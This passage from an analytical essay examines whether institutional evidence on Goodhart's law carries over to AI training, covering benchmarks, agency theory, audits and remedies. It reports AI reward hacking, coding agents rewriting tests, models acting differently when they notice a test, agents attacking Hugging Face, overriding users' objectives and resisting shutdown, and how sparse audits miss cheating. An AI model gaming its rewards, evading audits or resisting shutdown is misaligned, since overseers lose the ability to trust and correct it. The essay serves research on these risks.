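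OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Again, most of the faults came from how the benchmark was built, not from developers pursuing high scores.

| Problem | Effect on scores | Does optimizing the score cause it? |
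| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests reject correct code | Too low | No |
| Tests accept incomplete repairs | Too high | No, but optimization can exploit it |
| Training data include the answers | Too high | Partly, if at all |
| Companies publish only their best result | Too high | Yes |
| Companies train on leaderboard questions | Higher than general ability warrants | Yes, if they do it for the ranking |

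Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, attribute faulty tests, leaked answers and selective publication to Goodhart's law, and use them to argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability in AI. But their argument needs scores that overstate what models can do, and tests that reject correct code understate it. Treating every bad measure as an instance of the law also makes the law look better supported than it is.

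### What would refute the law?

People use "Goodhart's law" for at least three claims of very different strength.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | An imperfect measure can differ from the goal | Nothing |
| Moderate | Optimizing a measure weakens its link to the goal | The link holds or strengthens under heavy pressure |
| Strong | Optimizing a measure eventually makes the goal worse | The goal holds steady or keeps improving under the heaviest realistic pressure |

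Writers can easily argue for the trivial version of the law and then draw conclusions that need a stronger one. Hardly anyone would dispute Thomas and Uminsky's first principle, that any metric is only a proxy for what we care about, but their prediction that people will game the metric does not follow from it.

The ImageNet results refute the moderate version as a universal law, because after years of competition each point gained on the old test still came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. But Goodhart described only a tendency, which a single counterexample can't refute, though a finding that such cases are the norm would. Tests of the law should measure how much the goal improves for each extra point of the proxy, since the correlation between the two can fall among high scorers, or under good control, while the proxy remains useful.

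The strong version of the law needs a baseline, because "worse" can mean worse than the goal's best level or worse than it would have been with no target. Many of the language models trained hard against a fixed reward model got worse in the first sense, and some also got worse in the second. In the English emergency departments, deaths fell under the pressure the government applied, which counts against the strong version in the second sense. But a defender can always say that more pressure would eventually have done harm, so the strong version is testable only if it includes a limit on the pressure.

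The moderate version is as hard to refute as John and colleagues' Proposition C unless someone names the constraints in advance. Blum and Hardt named one, researchers' habit of ignoring small gains, four years before Recht and colleagues published their results. But Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for preferring this explanation to another, that the models are similar.

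A direct test would be to run two competitions on the same data. In one, entrants would see their exact score after each attempt. In the other, they would see a score only when it clearly beat the previous best. If the first competition did not produce more overfitting than the second, the habit would be a poor explanation. To test John and colleagues' hypothesis about complexity, independent judges would need to rate how many ways there are to raise each proxy before anyone looks at how it performed.

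### The missing base rate

The skeptic's main question is how often targets fail, and nobody seems to have answered it for institutions. A study to answer it would have to start from a list of targets compiled when they took effect, such as every numerical target a government announced in a given year. Researchers would draw 200 at random. Before looking at the results, they would write down each target's goal, find an independent measure of that goal, and record the stakes and any checks on the figures. They would then compare how closely the proxy tracked the goal before the target took effect and five years after.

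The study would also need comparison measures that nobody targeted, because statistical relationships change for many reasons. If 30% of the targets weakened but so did 25% of the comparison measures, targeting would explain little of the weakening. With 200 targets, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, precise enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. Measuring the goals would be the hardest step. Institutions that keep independent records are probably better run than most, so the study might underestimate how often targets fail elsewhere.

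A few existing studies do part of this. Roelofs and colleagues come closest, with 120 competitions chosen without regard to failure and an independent check in each. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) provides another rate, for the automatic search for good settings for a learning algorithm. *Overtuning* means that the search ends with settings that do better on the validation data, but worse on new data, than settings it had already found. This happened in about 40% of runs. Both studies cover only the narrow case in which the proxy is a sample of the goal.

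For institutions, the best approximation may be Andersen's comparison of targeted and untargeted monetary aggregates. It supports the moderate version, but it covers only one kind of target and does not rule out reverse causation. Schools and hospitals have far more targets than central banks. Many failures of those targets are well documented, but there is no count of the targets that never failed.

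## What institutional evidence can and cannot say about AI

Even a complete count of the institutional targets that failed would not tell an AI developer what to expect, unless there were some reason to think that AI systems fail in similar ways. People who draw lessons for AI from schools and hospitals seldom spell that reason out. Their argument seems to be:

1. Institutions and learning systems share a structure, in which a regulator rewards or selects agents by a proxy.
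2. In institutions, this structure produces Goodhart effects.
3. No difference between institutions and learning systems prevents it from doing the same in AI.
4. We should therefore expect Goodhart effects in AI.

The first premise is true, but it is also true of peacocks. The second is too strong. Higher stakes led some Chicago teachers to cheat, but the four-hour target in English emergency departments probably saved lives, and the same image tests remained informative after years of competition. The evidence shows only that the structure can produce Goodhart effects, so the conclusion weakens to the claim that they can occur in AI too. We already know that they do, because researchers have observed language models overoptimizing against reward models and coding agents rewriting tests.

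Institutional evidence is therefore useful mainly for questions that experiments on AI haven't answered, such as which safeguards will work on systems more capable than any that developers have trained. On such questions, the argument from institutions depends almost entirely on the third premise.

### What a good comparison needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 for a good argument by analogy. The two cases must share observable features. In the better-known case, those features must be causally linked to the feature we want to infer. The cases must also have no known difference in their essential properties or causes.

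These conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it. His prediction was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve and the thirteenth. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, also objects that whether a difference is essential depends on what we want to infer. His theory of analogy allows for this. It requires an explicit account of how the shared features lead to the result in the known case, and we then check whether the new case differs in the features that this account relies on.

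For example, a language model has no career to lose, which affects whether the threat of dismissal would stop it from cheating but not whether the highest of 100 noisy scores is too high.

The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a method for cases where we know much less about one side of the comparison. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) reviews Steel's book and its main example, aflatoxin, a mold toxin that causes cancer in rats. Rats and people process the toxin differently, so toxicologists can't assume that it also causes cancer in people. But if they had to learn the whole mechanism in people before relying on evidence from rats, they would no longer need that evidence. Philosophers call this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

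Steel's solution is to trace the mechanism in rats and compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that the most useful stages to compare are late ones that every effect has to pass through. We can divide a Goodhart effect into stages in the same way:

| Stage | School | Training run | Likely to differ? |
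| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proxy misses part of the goal | The exam covers only some skills | The tests cover only some faults | No |
| Something raises the proxy without serving the goal | Leaking the answers | Rewriting the tests | Depends on the exam and the tests |
| That behavior becomes more common | Teachers plan, copy each other or get replaced | An algorithm adjusts parameters, and the model may also plan | Yes |
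| Nobody stops it | Inspectors, colleagues and courts fail to act | Monitors and developers fail to act | Yes |

Anyone can check a particular exam or set of tests for easy ways to cheat, so a comparison of institutions and AI should focus on how cheating spreads and what might stop it.

Khosrowi doubts that this method helps much with prediction. It works best when the suspected effect has already happened, as with liver cancer in people exposed to aflatoxin, and researchers want to know what caused it. When a government wants to forecast the effect of a policy it hasn't tried, the late stages haven't happened yet, so researchers can't compare them. Similarly, developers can examine the highest-scoring answers of a model they have trained, but not those of a future model, for which they most need evidence from elsewhere.

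Steel's method also assumes that the cause works in only one direction. If aflatoxin caused some cancers and prevented others, we could find the same mechanism in people without knowing whether aflatoxin did more harm than good. Rewarding a proxy often both helps and harms the goal. The emergency target led doctors to treat patients faster and to make pointless admissions. So even if every stage matched, we could infer that rewarding a proxy tends to raise it, but not whether the goal would benefit on balance.

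### Which way the differences push

Most of the differences between institutions and learning systems have effects in both directions.

| Difference | Why the problem could be worse in AI | Why it could be milder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth and speed of search | Training tries far more behaviors, including strange ones | Developers can see problems within days instead of years |
| Number of copies | Every copy has the same bad habits, and copies may cooperate | One correction can reach them all |
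| Law, reputation and professional norms | A model has no license or career to lose | Courts and customers can punish its developer |
| Inspection and reruns | A model may behave differently if it notices a test | Developers can record every action and repeat the same situation |
| Power to reshape the agent | Rewards can create bad dispositions | Further training may remove them |

Some differences are a matter of degree, and researchers can adjust a forecast for them. In Khosrowi's example, if smaller classes help more where teachers are better, a researcher can lower the forecast for a district with worse teachers. The number of options searched is also a difference of degree. If all the options are equally good, the highest of 30 noisy estimates is about 2 standard deviations too high, and the highest of a million is about 4.9 too high. Neth gives heavy optimization as one reason to worry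 more about proxies in AI, which is sound reasoning for a noisy proxy. Neth's other reason is that an AI system may operate on a planetary scale, so its failures can do more damage than one person's.

Such an adjustment fails when the same action has opposite effects in institutions and in AI. In Anthropic's experiment, describing reward hacking as acceptable during training prevented the model from becoming more malicious in other ways. A school that told teachers it was acceptable to leak exam answers would presumably get more leaks and a worse staff culture. Someone who knew only about schools would therefore have advised Anthropic against a measure that worked.

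*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is mainly about the legal and social norms that AI systems lack. In one example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase, because the law, the mover's reputation and ordinary guilt fill the gap in the contract.

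They conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on outside norms in the same way. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on context. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, for example, nobody would care about the vase.

This difference has probably narrowed since 2018. The robot's only information about what people wanted was its reward, whereas a language model is trained on text that shows people object to breaking vases. But a model may not follow the norms it has learned, and it doesn't face the penalties a mover would for ignoring them. Kouremetis found that strict instructions greatly reduced cheating but didn't end it, which suggests that models can often tell what people want but don't reliably act on it.

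Developers' ability to reshape a model matters for proposals to govern AI as institutions govern people. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that institutions change the consequences of people's actions, not their desires. A property right, for instance, makes theft less worthwhile than trade without making anyone less greedy. The paper proposes aligning AI systems the same way. This could work for a finished model that weighs consequences consistently, but training changes the model itself.

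### What agency theory can show

Economists and lawyers have tried to apply the theory of delegation to AI in more detail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and rewards have gaps for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and more detailed contract terms cost more to write. Some terms are useless because a court couldn't verify them, just as developers can't yet turn some aims into a reward a system can learn from. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

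This is one of the better uses of institutional evidence because it concerns the writers of contracts and rewards, who are human in both cases. The parallel between workers and AI systems is weaker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that workers have their own interests, while designers give an AI system its goal. They reply that any gap between the stated reward and the true goal still creates a conflict of interest.

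They also suggest an AI version of "selling the firm to the agent", the economists' remedy of letting an agent keep all the profits of a business. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also earn rewards for the network's growth and advertising revenue, and lose them for bad publicity. This would have penalized some offensive mistakes that a reward for correct labels did not. But revenue and publicity are proxies too, and a network's revenue can rise while its users become worse off.

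The economist Robin Hanson drew a reassuring conclusion from the same theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear that AI would make easily measured goals so much easier to pursue that those goals would steer society in place of human intentions. Hanson treated this as a problem of *agency rents*, the extra gains that agents make because their employers can't see everything they know and do. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the agents in them earn only modest rents. For example, a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously worse off with cleverer ministers. In Hanson's view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to explain why.

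In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, argued that human agents also betray their employers when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position. The example of the young monarch supports Armstrong's point, because other ministers can understand what a clever minister is doing and may intervene.

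Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched the economic literature and consulted several economists, but found only two papers in which the employer is less rational than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot show that an AI system won't do something harmful that nobody foresaw. The models' conclusions can also change completely with small changes in the assumptions.

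Rents also leave out part of what Christiano feared. If a worker buys a gun with honestly earned wages and shoots the employer, the rents don't include that loss. However, Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition could keep rents low, because AI systems are much easier to copy than skilled workers.

Hanson replied that people can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. That is a fair answer to a general distrust of economic models, but not to the specific objection that these models leave out unforeseen actions. We know such actions happen, because developers have repeatedly failed to foresee how their systems would raise a reward.

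Carlier and Davidson also mention a historical argument for optimism from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the industrial revolution, people have used more proxies and optimized them harder, and life has kept getting better. This is good evidence against the claim that heavy optimization of proxies always ends badly. It is weaker evidence about AI, because science, courts and auditing developed over the same period and may have kept the proxies in check.

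Several papers take the analogy further. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the economics and common law of agency to identify the problems that AI agents raise. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists have already defined much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. These definitions may be useful, but the economists' theorems apply only if a model's goals are stable enough.

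An early experiment gives some reason to doubt that estimates from human agents apply to AI. A comment on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their users' objectives in a simple shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior more than GPT-4 when the researchers changed who knew what. These models are now old, but the result shows that two models from one company can respond quite differently to the same factor, so a single estimate of how strongly human agents respond to it could not be right for both.

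*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that Goodhart's law and the difficulty of supervising AI are "manifestations of the exact same underlying constraint", which is that AI can do work faster than anyone can reliably check it. That constraint may explain why people are relying on more proxies. But it can't cause every Goodhart effect, because British statisticians had reasonably accurate figures for M3 when the equation that used them failed.

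*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) instead builds a new economic model around AI. Each firm has an AI agent that divides its computing capacity between useful work and raising a score that the owner doesn't care about. The agent values both the score and the firm's profit. Suppose it values diverting b units of capacity to the score at 2 × log(1 + b), and each unit of useful work adds 1 to profit. It diverts capacity until the marginal value of diverting more falls to 1, which happens at b = 1.

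If agents throughout the economy divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If each unit now adds 1.25 to profit, the agent diverts only 0.6 units. But widespread diversion may also make a general disaster more likely, which Pinter assumes would reduce profits without affecting the scores. If the risk lowers expected profit by 20% and wages stay the same, the agent diverts 1.5 units. Together, these effects can give the economy two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

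The model shows a way markets could restrain AI systems that no study of schools or hospitals would reveal. But this restraint works only if an AI agent puts a steady value on its owner's profit, which experiments haven't shown. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This exercise does more to make the assumptions explicit than to show that they are right.

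### Do the same remedies work?

If a remedy works for the same reason in institutions and in machine learning, evidence from one is useful in the other. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several candidate remedies for institutions, including secret, random and diversified measures.

Averaging several measures reduces independent errors. In the university example, an applicant who scored 4 on one exam had an expected ability of 2. An applicant who averages 4 over four exams has an expected ability of 3.2, because averaging cuts the noise variance to a quarter. Developers can combine reward models in the same way, and Neth cites Coste and colleagues (2023), who found that this helps against overoptimization.

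Neth objects that a set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure. It can also miss features that nobody thought to measure. One hospital in England cancelled follow-up appointments, which none of the country's many health targets covered, and some patients lost their sight as a result. The benefit of using several proxies and this limitation both apply equally to AI, because they depend on what the proxies cover and not on how anyone responds to them.

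The Kenyan phone experiment gives good evidence that secrecy can keep a measure accurate, since standard rules predicted less well once people knew how the rules worked. Manheim warns that secrecy makes a system seem unfair and undermines trust. Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of an incentive, because people can't aim for something they don't know about.

In training, secrecy has no such effect. Choosing measures at random also affects models differently from people. If a developer picks one of four graders at random for each answer, the expected reward is the average of the four, so the model learns roughly what it would have learned if all four had graded every answer. If a teacher's bonus depended on one of four exams picked at random, a teacher who dislikes risk might prepare pupils for all four, or give up on the bonus.

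Secrecy matters for a model that reasons about its evaluation, but it can have bad effects. Uncertainty about the scorer made OpenAI's agents hold back illegitimate answers, and it also seems to have been the main reason they attacked Hugging Face. Unannounced hospital inspections rarely lead managers to do anything comparable.

A teacher who hears about an audit policy may stop cheating before the first audit, while training a model discourages only the cheating that audits catch. Suppose cheating gains 5 points, the penalty is 1,000 points, and an auditor checks one case in a hundred. The expected penalty is 10 points, so cheating loses points on average for both the teacher and the model. But if the model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts will contain about ten cheats. There is about a 90% chance that the audits will miss all ten, in which case training will reinforce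 every one.

Developers can compensate by auditing the highest-scoring answers first, or by using the audit results to improve the reward. Reddy M and Karmakar, for example, got much better final results when they kept updating their reward model with real test results. China's automatic monitors are a fairly close institutional parallel, because they too produced a better measure instead of deterring anyone.

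Audits can also have economy-wide side effects. In Pinter's model, if every firm spends more on checking its AI agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert capacity. Moving money from AI capacity to checking can work better, because it reduces diversion without lowering useful output.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimizer can reach the best possible state if someone keeps changing its proxy in the right way. At each point, the proxy has to track the feature where extra resources would add the most value and the one where they would add the least. If another hour of nursing would add 4 units of value in follow-up care, 2 in infection control and 1 in shortening waits, a hospital following this rule would move nurses from shortening waits to follow-up care, hold infection control constant, and measure again.

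Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on overall value, in which case nobody would need a proxy. The method also relies on compactness, the condition that Neth considers implausible. But Neth accepts more generally that changing a proxy can help, and defends people who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence, because replacing the test can be reasonable if it was only ever a proxy.

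Replacing a measure repeatedly should be easier in AI than in institutions. A developer can replace a reward model many times in one training run, without the objections that staff might raise. The Bank of England's economists rebuilt their money equations, but further deregulation disrupted the equations again within a few years. Teachers and hospitals also need time to adapt to each new target, and they may stop taking targets seriously if they change too often.

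**Weaker incentives, KL penalties and early stopping.** Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to self-driving cars. Because speed is easy to reward and courtesy to other drivers is not, they suggest rewarding speed less than its value alone would justify. This advice carries over well to training, where reducing one reward relative to another changes which behavior scores best, just as it changes what pays best for a worker. But reducing every reward by the same proportion affects training only if the rewards are traded off against something else, such as a KL penalty.

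The institutional counterpart of early stopping is suspending a target once it starts to do harm. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, because it requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to know, since effects may take years to appear and a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. A government may also have legal reasons to continue with a failing target. An AI system might resist being switched off, though Neth notes it is unclear how much of the resistance seen so far is role-play.

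In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, stopping early often gave up gains that further optimizing the proxy would have brought, so they recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. That advice would make sense for a hospital too, but simulated grids can't show how much the hospital would lose by stopping too soon.

### Can AI experiments inform institutions?

Controlled experiments have shaped a real institution before. When the American government wanted to auction broadcasting licenses in 1993–94, researchers tested several sets of auction rules in laboratories. Russo reports that the government used the winning set in 1994 and got the results it expected. The laboratory and the real auction both had human bidders under the same rules, so the main differences were the stakes and the bidders' experience.

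An experiment with language models also replaces the human bidders, so its numbers are much harder to use. If 30% of AI agents exploit a proposed hospital target, we can't infer that 30% of managers would, because models differ too much from one another, let alone from people.

AI agents could help with what Manheim calls *pre-gaming*, imagining before adopting a measure how people might exploit it. Suppose a ministry gives a draft target to a thousand agents, and one notices that the waiting-time clock doesn't start until a patient leaves the ambulance. Officials can confirm the loophole by reading the draft, whether or not the agent thinks like a manager. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* suggests that trained models are good at finding such loopholes in real regulations. If the agents find none, the target may still have some, because managers know things about their hospitals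 that aren't in the draft.

### Inferences that survive, by type of effect

The regressional effect applies to AI almost completely, because the same correction works for any noisy score that meets its statistical assumptions. The benefit of a second independent measure applies too. A developer can learn this from the mathematics without institutional evidence, but decades of disappointing projects show how often people forget to make the correction.

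The extremal effect is a risk in AI as well as in institutions. A proxy that worked among ordinary hospitals or ordinary answers may fail among the highest scorers, so both regulators should examine those first. AI systems can search much further beyond the familiar range, which is a reason to expect more trouble from this effect than institutions have had. But the point where a proxy starts to fail depends on the particular proxy, so for a reward model it can't be inferred from hospital studies.

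The causal form of Goodhart's law carries over from institutions to AI wherever the same kind of action, such as editing a gradebook or test files, breaks the link between proxy and goal. Neither a ministry nor a training algorithm can advance a goal by raising a proxy that doesn't cause it. Institutional evidence is a good source of failures to check for, but developers can't use it to predict how quickly training will produce one.

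Institutional evidence about the adversarial effect transfers least reliably to AI, because the effect depends on the agent's knowledge and goals. If a model predicts how it will be judged and acts on that prediction, the experience of inspectors and auditors is relevant, and developers should expect the model to search for gaps in the inspection. If cheating is only a trained habit, there is no such reasoning for threats or secrecy to influence, and the remedy is to change the training.

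Ordinary workplaces are probably the wrong comparison for AI systems far more capable than the people who supervise them. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying rulers whose own guards killed them, and what other rulers did to prevent it.
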